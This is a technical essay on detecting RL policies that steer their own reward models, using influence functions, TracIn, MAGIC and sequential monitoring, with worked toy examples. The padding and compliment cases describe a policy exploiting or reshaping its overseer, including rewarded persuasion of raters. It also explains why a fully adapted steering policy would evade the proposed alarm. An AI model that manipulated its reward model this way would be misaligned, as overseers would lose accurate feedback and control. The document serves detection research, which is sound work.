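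In the simplest case, a model learns a single number $\phi$ from the values 2, 4, 4 and 6, using half the squared error as its loss. The solution is the average, 4, and $H$ is 1, so the influence of the value 6 is $-(4 - 6) = 2$. Removing an example is the same as giving it an extra weight of $-1/n$, so the formula predicts that removing the 6 will lower $\phi$ by $2/4$, to 3.5. Retraining on the other three values gives 3.33. The results differ because the formula is a linear estimate, and this example doesn't show how well it works for large networks.

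The estimate extends to any quantity $f$ that depends on the parameters. By the chain rule, extra weight on $z$ changes $f$ at the rate $\nabla_\phi f^\top \mathcal{I}(z)$. For example, $f$ could be the score of one answer, or how much higher, on average, a reward model scores answers that open with a compliment.

### The policy as leader, the reward model as follower

Gauthier and colleagues bring the two ideas together for iterated RLHF. They treat the loop as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a choice and a follower then makes its best response. The policy leads, since its parameters $\theta$ determine which answers the reward model will train on. The reward model follows by training to the parameters $\phi^*(\theta)$ that minimise its loss $L(\theta, \phi)$ on those answers. The policy's expected reward, including the effect of this response, is

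$$F(\theta) = J\big(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)\big)$$

where $J$ is the usual objective of average score minus the KL penalty.

Which party moves first determines whose influence the gradient measures. *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) treats the reward model's parameters as the first move and the policy as the response. Its gradient includes how a change in the reward affects the policy, and therefore the answers that raters will compare. That helps a designer choose a good reward function, but it measures the overseer's influence on the policy. Measuring the policy's influence on the overseer requires the policy to move first.

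With the policy as leader, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta F = \underbrace{\nabla_\theta J}_{\text{ordinary policy gradient}} + \underbrace{\left(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\phi J}_{\text{parameter-steering term}}$$

PPO and REINFORCE follow only the first part. To calculate the second, one has to know how the reward model's solution moves with the policy. At that solution the slope of the loss is zero, whatever the policy:

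$$\nabla_\phi L\big(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)\big) = 0$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $\theta$, and solving for the unknown derivative, gives

$$\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\phi\theta} L$$

This is LOLA's shaping term with the inverse Hessian in place of the step size. In the two-agent game above, agent 2's Hessian is 1, so agent 2 would reach $\theta_2 = \theta_1$ if it trained to convergence. As the leader, agent 1 would then choose $\theta_1 = 1$, giving up 0.5 to gain 1.

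### A bonus for every output

In this form the steering term is a product of large matrices that would mean little to anyone looking for steering. Gauthier and colleagues prove that it has a simpler reading. The policy's parameters enter the reward model's loss only through the probability of each output, and the derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm. The mixed derivative $\nabla^2_{\phi\theta} L$ is therefore an average over the policy's outputs, and multiplying by $-H^{-1}$ turns the loss gradient of each output into its influence function:

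$$\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{I}(x, y)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big)^\top\Big]$$

Now let $\bar g = \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x, y)]$, the direction in which the reward model's parameters would have to move to raise the policy's average score fastest. The steering term becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b(x, y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad b(x, y) = \bar g^\top\, \mathcal{I}(x, y)$$

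This term has the same form as an ordinary policy gradient, with $b$ in place of the reward $r$. A policy that took its effect on the reward model into account would therefore behave like an ordinary policy whose reward for each output was $r + b$. The bonus $b$ is positive if training the reward model on that output would raise the policy's average score, and negative if it would lower it. The KL penalty doesn't contribute to $b$ because it doesn't depend on the reward model.

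On this view, each of a policy's outputs has its own steering score, so developers can sort the outputs by score and read them. Counterfactual retraining gives only one score for a whole set of outputs, unless developers retrain again for each subset.

For reward models that learn from comparisons, Gauthier and colleagues pair each answer $y$ from the policy with an answer $y'$ from a reference policy. The pull of one comparison on the parameters is then

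$$\big(P_\phi(y \succ y') - P^*(y \succ y')\big)\,\nabla_\phi\big[r_\phi(x, y) - r_\phi(x, y')\big]$$

where $P_\phi$ is the reward model's predicted probability that raters prefer the policy's answer and $P^*$ is the true probability. The first factor is the reward model's overconfidence in the policy's answer. The bonus for $y$ is an average over the answers it might meet. If the policy writes both answers in a pair, as in the usual iterated loop, the second answer contributes another steering term of the same kind.

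### A policy that pads its answers

An invented example with one parameter on each side makes the whole calculation short enough to follow by hand. A reward model scores an answer by its length, $r = \phi y$. An honest answer has length $y = 1$, and a padded one has length $y = 2$. Both are truly worth 1, and raters report their true worth. The policy pads with probability $p$, and there is no KL penalty. The reward model minimises half the squared error,

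$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - p)(\phi - 1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p\,(2\phi - 1)^2$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\phi^* = \frac{1 + p}{1 + 3p}$$

If the policy never pads, $\phi^* = 1$. The reward model then correctly scores honest answers at 1, but it has not been trained on padded answers and would score them at 2. The policy's average score is $\phi(1 + p)$. With $\phi$ fixed at 1, the ordinary gradient with respect to $p$ is $+1$, so a myopic policy starts to pad.

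The steering term is the effect of $\phi$ on the average score, $1 + p$, times the effect of $p$ on $\phi^*$:

$$(1 + p) \times \frac{-2}{(1 + 3p)^2}$$

At $p = 0$ this is $-2$, and the total gradient is $1 - 2 = -1$, so a policy whose gradient included its effect on the reward model would not start to pad.

The bonuses for individual outputs lead to the same result. At $p = 0$, the Hessian and $\bar g$ are both 1. The loss gradient of a padded answer is $(2 - 1) \times 2 = 2$, so its influence on $\phi$ and its bonus are both $-2$. An honest answer has no error to correct, so its bonus is 0. With the bonus included, a padded answer earns $2 - 2 = 0$ and an honest answer earns 1.

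The picture changes as the policy pads more:

| Share of padded answers | $\phi^*$ | Ordinary gradient | Steering term | Total | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +1 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | +0.67 | −0.67 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 1 |

The ordinary gradient is positive in every row. If the reward model retrains after each small update, a myopic policy keeps padding until all its answers are padded, and it ends with the same average score it started with. Each update raises its score under the current reward model, but the next retraining lowers the reward for length. By the end, the reward model gives honest answers 0.5, half of what they are worth.

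Including the steering term doesn't guarantee honesty either. A policy that follows the total gradient will stop padding if it starts out padding less than one third of its answers, but will end up padding all of them if it starts above one third. This is because a policy that already pads most of its answers has trained the reward model to underrate honest ones.

The sign of the steering term also depends on the raters. Suppose padding impresses them, so they value a padded answer at 3. At $p = 0$, the influence of a padded answer is then $+2$ instead of $-2$, the total gradient is $+3$, and both parts favour padding. Gauthier and colleagues describe an optimal foresighted policy as self-correcting, but their derivation assumes that the reward model's labels come from true utility. If the policy can persuade raters, the steering term rewards persuasion.

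### When the reward model has one best solution

The derivation requires the reward model's loss to be *strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upward in every direction and so has a single lowest point. Otherwise, $\phi^*(\theta)$ may not be a well-defined function. A neural network usually has many solutions, and the one that training finds depends on the random seed, as the differences between Banerjee and colleagues' ten reward models suggest.

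Gauthier and colleagues tested the condition on a small neural reward model by calculating the Hessian at 81 points in a training run. The loss curved downward in at least one direction at every point. This matters because inverting the Hessian reverses the sign of the predicted movement along any such direction. They list the assumption among their limitations.

The condition holds for one practical kind of reward model, in which developers freeze the network and train only a linear scoring layer on top. The Bradley-Terry loss is then convex in the trained weights, and a penalty on their size makes it strongly convex. Gauthier and colleagues trained their reward model for language in roughly this way, updating only its last layer.

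The Hessian of such a layer is also small. Koh and Liang estimate that forming and inverting a Hessian takes about $nq^2 + q^3$ operations for $n$ examples and $q$ parameters. For 10,000 comparisons and 1,000 weights, that is about 11 billion operations, which an ordinary laptop can do in seconds. For a reward model with 8 billion trainable parameters, $q^3$ alone is about $5 \times 10^{29}$. Computing the exact steering term therefore seems feasible for last-layer reward models, but not for the larger class that developers train end to end.

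The leader-follower picture also assumes that the reward model trains nearly to convergence before each policy update. If it takes only a few steps between updates, LOLA's one-step formula may be the better description.

### Cheaper versions

For larger reward models, developers have to avoid the inverse Hessian. TracIn does so by following the steps of training. As Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, explain, one gradient step on an example $z$ lowers the loss on another example $z'$ by roughly the step size times the inner product of their two gradients. The practical version adds up these products over saved copies of the model, known as checkpoints:

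$$\text{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_i \eta_i\, \nabla\ell(\phi_i, z)^\top\, \nabla\ell(\phi_i, z')$$

The method requires computing one gradient per example per checkpoint. Using only selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research.

An influence function estimates what would happen if one example were removed and training started again, whereas TracIn estimates each example's share of the learning that took place. This matters if a policy has opened a thousand answers with nearly the same compliment. Removing one of them would change almost nothing, although together they may have changed the reward model a great deal, and TracIn gives each answer a share of that change. Garima and colleagues also note that the formula can estimate the effect that examples outside the training set would have had if training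 had used them at each checkpoint, so developers could score a policy's new answers before deciding whether to train on them.

To get a steering score that they can compute during training, Gauthier and colleagues make three simplifications. They replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, use the reward model's current parameters instead of its converged ones, and replace $\bar g$ with the gradient of the output's own score. The result is proportional to a TracIn score of the output on itself, or how much training on an answer would change the score of that same answer. With squared error and a true value $U$, it is

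$$\tilde b(x, y) = -\big(r_\phi(x, y) - U(x, y)\big)\,\big\lVert\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x, y)\big\rVert^2$$

In the padding example at $p = 0$, this gives $-4$ for a padded answer and 0 for an honest one, compared with exact bonuses of $-2$ and 0.

The simplification is a bigger problem when searching for steering than it is in training. A squared length can't be negative, so the sign of $\tilde b$ depends only on whether the reward model overrates the answer. The exact bonus also includes the effect on the policy's other answers. If correcting the score of one overrated answer would raise the scores of the others, the exact bonus for that answer would be positive and the simplified one negative. A policy that gives up reward on some outputs to gain more on others would therefore look harmless, or even self-defeating, by the simplified measure.

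Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix seems less damaging, at least in a small model. Over the same 81 points, the gradients that Gauthier and colleagues calculated with and without the inverse Hessian had an average cosine similarity of 0.956, where 1 means the same direction. But both gradients are approximations, and the convexity assumption behind the more exact one failed at every point. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) gives some reason for caution with real preference data, because plain gradient similarity was better than influence functions at finding comparisons that helped a reward model but possibly worse at finding harmful ones.

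The simplified score still needs the true value $U$, which nobody can observe. Gauthier and colleagues therefore propose a third version, which compares the scores that two successive reward models give to the same answer:

$$\hat b(x, y) = r_{\phi_t}(x, y) - r_{\phi_{t-1}}(x, y)$$

If the only update between the two was a gradient step on this answer, the difference is approximately $\eta\,\tilde b$. In practice the update used other answers, so the method assumes that the reward model's errors on those answers resemble its errors on this one. For comparisons, the researchers estimate the reward model's overconfidence from the change in the gap between two answers. In their language-model experiment, this estimate had the right sign for about 93% of 3,649 candidate answers, judged against the preferences of the model that stood in for raters.

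The checkpoint version is probably the least useful of the three for detection, because it compares successive reward models without a baseline. It would also produce large values for a reward model that had learned from another policy.

### From a training correction to a detector

Gauthier and colleagues use the steering term to change how a policy trains. Their method, *foresighted policy optimisation*, adds a multiple of the bonus to each output's reward, so that training rewards or penalises the policy for its effect on the reward model. They report that a small language model gave better answers when trained this way than with standard iterated RLHF. Their only suggestion that the term could be used for auditing is in a discussion of related work, and nobody seems to have built a detector from it yet.

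To test for steering, developers could train a reward model on answers from a reference policy. They would then collect answers to the same prompts from the policy under test, have raters compare them, and calculate the influence of each comparison without training on it. Multiplying each influence by $\bar g$ and averaging gives the rate at which training on the tested policy's answers would raise that policy's own scores. Multiplying instead by the gradient of a probe, such as the average score lead of complimentary answers, gives the rate at which training would shift that preference. Developers would compare either average with the same figure for the reference policy's answers.

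A correction meant to keep a policy faithful to what people want needs their true preferences, but this detector needs only the labels the reward model will learn from. In iterated RLHF, raters already supply those labels before every retraining.

The comparison works only if the reward model has not yet adapted to the answers under test. The current reward model has already trained on the tested policy's answers, so if there is no penalty on the parameters, the average of the exact bonus over those answers is always zero, however much steering has taken place. This is because training stops where the pulls of all the examples cancel, so their influences cancel too. In the padding example with one third of answers padded, each padded answer has an influence of $-1/3$ on $\phi$ and each honest one has $+1/6$. There are twice as many honest answers, so the average is zero, even though $\phi$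 has fallen from 1 to 0.67.

The test does detect the change when the reward model has been trained on a policy that never pads. Suppose the tested policy pads half its answers. The average influence of its answers on $\phi$ is then $0.5 \times (-2) = -1$, against 0 for the reference policy. The negative sign means that the tested policy is affecting its overseer by lowering the scores of answers like its own, which works against its own reward.

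In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a related detector for biased labels. They trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B on 15,000 comparisons, after switching 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers or, in a second dataset, 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones. They then calculated how much each comparison raised the reward model's loss on a validation set of unbiased examples, and flagged those that raised it by more than a threshold. This method found the altered labels better than several others, including asking GPT-4o. When they applied it to the original data, human annotators judged 47 of 100 flagged comparisons to be mislabelled.

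The study also shows that storing the gradients is manageable. Each comparison's gradient took up 160 megabytes, and the gradients for the whole dataset took up 2.4 terabytes. Compressing them in a way that roughly preserves their inner products reduced the total to under 4 gigabytes.

A search for bad labels would still miss some steering. In Hahm and colleagues' keyword experiment, the reward model learned to favour "AI" although the rater's choices were sound. Developers could find the problem with an influence score only if they measured influence on the right examples, such as matched pairs that differ in the keyword. Min and colleagues similarly stress that the validation set has to target the bias in question.

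A detector based on influence would need much less computation than counterfactual retraining, since it computes one gradient per comparison instead of training several new reward models. Developers would still want to repeat the calculation with several seeds, because an example's influence can vary between training runs. *f-INE* (2025) turns influence into a hypothesis test that allows for this randomness. In one experiment, instructions planted in a fine-tuning dataset made a language model more negative about Joe Biden. More than 60% of the planted instructions were among the 20% of examples that the test ranked most influential, compared with 44% for an earlier method.

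### What a gradient reveals about pursuit

A large positive steering term shows that the policy would gain by shifting its reward model in the direction its outputs push, but not that the policy is acting on that incentive. The gradients also give some evidence about whether it is, because myopic training stops where the ordinary gradient is zero, while foresighted training stops where the ordinary gradient and the steering term cancel. In the two-agent game, these points are $\theta_1 = 0$ and $\theta_1 = 0.5$, respectively.

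Developers could therefore look for a policy that persistently gives up current reward in the direction of the steering term. Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma test looks for the same behaviour, but here developers would not need to plant the incentive. The evidence would be ambiguous. In the padding example, a policy that never pads has an ordinary gradient of $+1$ and a steering term of $-2$, which is what a foresighted policy would show. But the policy may instead never have discovered padding, or it may have learned to write concisely from its earlier training.

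The auditing method that Gauthier and colleagues suggest would look for something else. After myopic training has converged, the ordinary gradient is zero but the steering term usually isn't, and they propose monitoring this remainder with a sequential test. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe such tests for repeated games. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and bets, after each round, that an agent would have earned more from some alternative action. The stake is multiplied by

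$$1 - \lambda\,(\text{payoff received} - \text{payoff of the alternative})$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet. If the agents are in equilibrium, no alternative is better on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. An alternative that would have paid 0.2 more in every round, with $\lambda = 0.2$, multiplies the stake by 1.04 each time and triggers the alarm after 77 rounds. Developers can check after every round without raising the risk of a false alarm. The basic version assumes that agents draw their actions from a fixed strategy, which a policy in training does not do.

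In iterated RLHF, an alarm of this kind would mean that the policy is *failing* to account for its effect on the reward model. Gauthier and colleagues want to catch that failure because they believe it leads myopic policies to exploit a reward model's errors. But a policy that had fully adapted to its influence over the reward model would not set off the alarm, because the two gradients would sum to zero. Detecting deliberate steering would therefore require examining each gradient separately.

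All of these calculations require an overseer with parameters and a known loss function. They have no direct equivalent for a human rater, or for a model judge that shifts because of what it has just read. Even for a reward model, a gradient describes only small changes. In the padding example, the slope at $p = 0$ predicts that $\phi$ will fall from 1 to 0 if the policy pads half its answers, but with retraining it falls only to 0.6.

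## Whether influence functions can replace retraining

Developers could use influence functions instead of counterfactual retraining, which required ten reward models in the compliment example, but only if the functions can predict the result of retraining. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) reviews studies in which influence estimates differed from the results of retraining neural networks. The causes include loss functions with many minima, random starting parameters and the path that training takes.

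Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that two influence scores can both be exact and still disagree, because they measure the effects of different changes. They consider this a more basic cause of such mismatches than crude approximation, which researchers have usually blamed.

### Three choices behind an influence score

In Li and colleagues' framework, an influence has no definite value until someone has chosen a behaviour, an intervention and a training process. The behaviour $B$ is the number whose change matters, such as the loss on a test question. The intervention is what happens to the training example, which might be removing it or raising its weight. The training process is how the model gets from the altered data to new parameters, whether by full retraining or by a single gradient step. The influence of example $k$ on a query $q$ is then

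$$I(q, k) = \mathbb{E}\big[B(q;\ \theta_k^{\text{cf}}) - B(q;\ \theta)\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the actual model and $\theta_k^{\text{cf}}$ for those that the intervention and the training process would produce. The average runs over any randomness in training.

Li and colleagues wanted to study disagreement without approximation error, so they needed a model whose influences they could calculate almost exactly. They chose logistic regression because its loss has a single lowest point, and trained it on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They ranked 1,000 training pictures by their influence on each of 1,000 queries, changed one of the three choices at a time, and compared the rankings. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of examples in the same order and 0 if they agree on half of the pairs.

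| Choice varied | Rankings compared | $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss on the query, and margin over the strongest rival class | 0.75 |
| Behaviour | Loss on the query, and the model's raw output score (logit) | 0.41 |
| Intervention | Removing the example, and raising its weight very slightly | 0.98 |
| Intervention | Removing the example, and raising its weight a lot | 0.77 |
| Training process | One gradient step, and five gradient steps | 0.96 |
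| Training process | One gradient step, and re-optimising (inverse Hessian) | 0.04 |

In the last row, the most relevant one here, the one-step ranking and the inverse-Hessian ranking put a random pair of pictures in the same order about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. In a small neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs, $\tau$ was 0.06. TracIn adds up one-step effects, while influence functions use the inverse Hessian. Developers who run both on one reward model should therefore expect different rankings, which doesn't prove that either calculation went wrong.

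The rankings agreed better at the top. In the clothing experiment, the two lists of the most influential 5% shared 38% of their members, compared with 5% expected by chance. This is more encouraging for developers who want to flag only a few answers. It may also help explain why Gauthier and colleagues could drop the inverse Hessian without changing the direction of their overall gradient much, since the largest contributions dominate a sum.

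### Making the choices for an overseer

For steering, the behaviour might be how much higher, on average, the reward model scores complimentary answers on a set of probe pairs. The intervention is to replace the tested policy's answers with a reference policy's answers and have raters label the replacements. The training process is whatever the developers do between rounds. A standard influence function instead usually measures the loss on some validation examples, changes the weight of a comparison slightly, and re-optimises around the current solution.

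For a single probe pair, the loss can replace the score lead. The Bradley-Terry loss falls whenever the preferred answer's lead rises, and Li and colleagues prove that exact rankings stay the same when one behaviour always rises with another, so ranking by loss reverses the ranking by lead. Over 100 pairs, the two rankings may not be exact reverses, because the loss responds most to pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly, while an average lead counts every pair equally.

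Their experiments on a language model show how much a poor choice can worsen a ranking. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, including 500 with a wrong answer and another 500 with the right answer but an irrelevant explanation. They graded each ranking on a scale where a random order gets about 0.1 and a perfect one gets 1. For finding the wrong answers, rankings based on the logit or margin of the answer scored 0.64 to 0.94, while rankings based on the loss over the explanation scored only 0.11 to 0.13. For the irrelevant explanations, the explanation loss worked better.

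In another experiment, 500 poisoned examples trained the model to answer wrongly when a certain kind of phrase appeared in a certain context. TracIn, applied to the logit of the wrong answer, found these examples with a grade of 0.87. Li and colleagues then removed the 10% of examples it ranked highest and retrained. The retrained model gave the intended wrong answer to 5.3% of triggered questions, down from 80.9%. Removing all the poison lowered the share to 5.0%. This is the best evidence in the study that a score that takes little compute can find the cause of a learned behaviour.

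The method worked only with the right query. When the researchers left out the trigger or the activating context, or measured the correct answer instead of the planted one, no score exceeded 0.31. An audit of a reward model also needs probes that contain the habit. If a habit is hard to put into probe pairs, developers could measure influence on a direction inside the network that represents it, as *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) does for language models. The simplest versions of that paper's method matched or outperformed standard influence functions and ran more than 20 times faster.

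The best training process to assume depends on how developers update the overseer. If they train the existing reward model for a few more steps each round, one-step scores describe what happens fairly well. If they start again from the pretrained network and pool all the comparisons, re-optimisation is a closer description.

### How often influential examples carry the property

Li and colleagues planted errors during fine-tuning. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) instead tested influence functions on language models trained from scratch, using properties that occur naturally in text. They picked a property, such as a grammatical construction, and removed every sentence containing it from the training data. They then trained one model on the full data and another on the filtered data, and kept only the test sentences that the full model got right and the filtered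 model got wrong. The full model must have learned to handle those sentences largely from the removed text, so a good influence score should point to that text.

The study compared three approximations on models similar to GPT-2, trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. GradSim omits the Hessian and compares gradients directly. TrackStar estimates the curvature of the loss from correlations among gradients, and K-FAC approximates each layer's Hessian using two smaller matrices.

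The share of the ten highest-scoring training sentences that had the property reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", 51% for word order in questions and for words such as "anymore" that normally need a negative, and only 30% for reflexives such as "himself". The share was also low for facts, at most 35% for a model trained on a general corpus and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts. GradSim did worst throughout, which is reason for caution about steering scores that replace the Hessian with the identity matrix.

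The baseline, a keyword search, found sentences with reflexives perfectly and matched the best influence method on word order in questions, but it did worse on the other properties. For a habit as visible as the keyword "AI" in Hahm and colleagues' experiment, developers might do as well by searching for the word.

The percentages may understate how well the scores worked. Many of the other highly ranked sentences were related to the property without having it. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "the boy" goes with "himself". Similarly, a policy might teach its reward model to score compliments highly partly through warm answers that contain no compliments, and a search for compliments would miss those answers. Only removing such examples and retraining would show whether they had much effect.

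Retraining was itself a weak reference for facts. Of 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia, the full model learned only 261 that the filtered model did not. Models evidently picked up or guessed some facts without the sentences they were expected to learn them from, so there was often no clear source.

For reflexives and for words like "anymore", Sindlinger and colleagues could find the property only by subtracting the influence on a nearly identical incorrect sentence from the influence on a correct one. Probe pairs for a reward model already allow this subtraction, because the two answers differ only in the habit under test.

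### Finding biased preference labels

The closest test on an overseer is Min and colleagues' search for biased labels in a reward model's training data. They tested influence functions against other methods, including two that measure how far a comparison lies from trusted validation examples and two that use the reward model's uncertainty. They also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro which answer in each pair was more helpful.

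Influence functions reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.80 for labels altered to favour length and 0.71 for labels altered to favour sycophancy. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered label gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unaltered one. Methods based on distance or uncertainty reached about 0.6. At the same rate of false alarms, influence functions also found more of the altered labels than either language model, with a margin over GPT-4o of 5.3% for length and 14.8% for sycophancy.

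An AUC of 0.71 still leaves many false alarms when biased labels are rare. Suppose a threshold catches half the altered labels but also flags a fifth of the unaltered ones. With 4.17% of labels altered, as in the sycophancy experiment, only about one flag in ten would be correct. In the original dataset, 47 of 100 flagged comparisons were mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. So the scores can help show where in a dataset to look, but someone still has to check each case.

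About 50 validation examples were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. Using a validation set from a different dataset lowered the AUC to 0.62. Min and colleagues also reversed the labels with the most harmful scores and retrained, which raised the reward model's accuracy on the validation sets. However, they had used the same sets to choose which labels to reverse, so some of the gain may be specific to those sets.

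Steering is probably harder to find than biased labels. A reversed label contradicts most of the other comparisons, so the trained reward model still ranks that pair against its label, and the pair's loss gradient stays large. When a policy repeats a habit, the resulting comparisons reinforce one another, so the reward model learns to rank them as labeled and each one's gradient becomes small.

### When many answers share a habit

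An invented reward model with one parameter shows how far single-example scores can mislead. Let $\phi$ be the score that the reward model adds for a compliment. A penalty pulls $\phi$ toward 0, and each of $k$ comparisons pulls it toward 1 with the same strength as the penalty. The solution is

$$\phi = \frac{k}{k + 1}$$

With 99 such comparisons, $\phi$ is 0.99. The influence of one more comparison is the slope of this formula, $1/(k+1)^2$, or 0.0001. Adding up the influences of all 99 predicts that removing them would lower $\phi$ by about 0.01, but removing them lowers it to zero.

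Developers could instead calculate influence on a reward model trained only on the reference policy's answers, where $k = 0$. The slope there is 1, so the sum predicts that adding the 99 comparisons will raise $\phi$ by 99. The true rise is 0.99. Both calculations get the direction right, but the earlier one gives a hundredth of the true effect and this one gives a hundred times the true effect. Li and colleagues write the exact effect as the sum of local influences along the whole path from one dataset to the other. Developers could approximate that sum by training reward models on several mixtures of the two datasets, though this requires more training.

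The same problem occurs in language models. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on made-up facts and varied how many documents taught each one. They measured recall, the share of those documents that a method ranked at the top. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, recall fell from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, and from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK, another widely used method. A policy that has picked up a habit also produces many examples that teach the same thing.

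Yu and colleagues found a partial remedy. The gradient of the usual training loss includes a factor $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct token, so once a model has learned something well, the text that taught it gets a low score. They corrected the loss by removing this factor, and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. On average, recall rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. They also tested the loss correction on another dataset by removing the top-ranked documents and retraining. With TRAK, this reduced the model's accuracy on the facts by 40%, compared with 8% before the correction.

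The first part of this remedy can be adapted simply to reward models. The Bradley-Terry loss contains the same factor, so a pair that the reward model already ranks correctly has little effect on its parameters. Removing the factor amounts to taking the gradient of the score gap between the two answers instead of the gradient of the loss. Nobody seems to have tested whether this helps detect steering.

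Deleting flagged examples may be a poor way to check them. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning data for each of four language models. They were looking for examples that affect whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing their responses with ones that declined to answer, or with ones that did the opposite, had strong effects in the intended direction, larger than those of rewriting randomly chosen examples.

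Replacing a tested policy's answers with a reference policy's answers is also a kind of rewriting. The linear prediction for this swap is the influence of the new comparison minus the influence of the old one, so the old comparison's score alone is incomplete. But Luo and colleagues' replacement responses taught the target behaviour directly. Their result shows that influence functions can find examples where new responses have a large effect, but it doesn't prove that the original responses caused the behaviour.

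### Noise between training runs

Part of the disagreement with retraining comes from retraining itself. If $f$ is the quantity that developers measure after retraining, and $\hat f$ is the prediction, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f)$$

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calls the first term reducible error because a better method would lower it. The second term is the variation between random seeds, which no method can predict from the data.

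This noise limits what retraining can verify. In the compliment example, the reward models within each group differed with a standard deviation of about 0.25. If removing one comparison changed the lead for compliments by 0.01, detecting that change at two standard errors would take 5,000 reward models in each group, whereas the 0.7-point gap between whole sets of answers was clear with five. Retraining is therefore most informative about large groups of answers. Because linear influence scores are most accurate for small changes, researchers can't easily check them on single comparisons, where they should work best.

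Ilyas and Engstrom avoid the problem by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data. Training on the same data then always produces the same model, so if the data changes, any difference in the model comes from that change. This suits questions about steering, which usually concern a particular overseer. Developers who want to know how a policy would affect reward models of that kind in general can average the results over several seeds.

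### Differentiating the whole training run

Once the randomness is fixed, influence can be calculated without assuming that training has reached a minimum of the loss. *Unrolled* methods treat training as one long calculation and differentiate through its steps. According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), this lets them account for the learning-rate schedule, the optimiser's bias towards certain solutions, and when in training an example appeared.

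Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, computes this derivative exactly by working backward through the training run. They removed random sets of 1% of the training data, retrained, and compared the measured losses with MAGIC's predictions. The correlation was 0.96 for a small image classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than guessing.

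Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) report in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that one backward pass takes about as much compute as training the model. MAGIC needs a separate pass for every quantity of interest, so thousands of test questions take a lot of compute. Chen and colleagues reduce the compute by measuring well-chosen combinations of questions and estimating the rest. A test for steering may not need this shortcut, because the average lead over 100 probe pairs is a single number and one pass gives every comparison's influence on it.

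For five seeds, MAGIC would require developers to train five reward models and run five backward passes. That takes roughly as much computation as training the ten reward models in the compliment example, but it gives developers a score for each comparison, and raters don't have to label a reference set.

SOURCE is an unrolled method that needs less compute. It divides training into segments and assumes that the gradients and the curvature behave the same way throughout each one (*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, 2025). In Yu and colleagues' tests on made-up facts, its recall stayed below 0.35 with the standard loss. SOURCE might do better at predicting the result of retraining, which is a different task from finding the documents that state a fact.

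Even an exact derivative only measures the effect of a small change, so in the one-parameter example MAGIC would also predict a fall of 0.01 from removing all 99 comparisons. Its high correlations come from removing a random 1% of the data, which would take out about one of the 99 and leave the rest to produce the same habit. They don't show that MAGIC can predict the effect of removing all the data behind a habit.

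MAGIC also requires *smooth* training, in which a small change in the data weights changes the derivative only slightly. Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that many standard training recipes are not smooth, though developers can often find a similar one that is. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) also reports that whether the method is valid depends on the training recipe. If developers have to change the recipe to calculate an influence, they learn how the policy affects a slightly different reward model from the one they use.

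### When a score justifies a retraining check

An inaccurate influence score is still useful for deciding which answers to test by retraining if the answers it flags change a reward model clearly more than the same number chosen at random or by keyword. The comparison with simple methods matters because *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that no attribution method was best at all the language-model tasks it tested, and that simpler baselines sometimes did as well. Performance also dropped substantially when the data included safe examples that looked like the harmful ones.

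Li and colleagues' backdoor result suggests that influence scores can meet this standard when the cause is a small, distinct part of the data and the probes match the behaviour. There is less reason to trust the scores when a habit appears in half of a policy's answers, so a low score should not be grounds for clearing such a policy.

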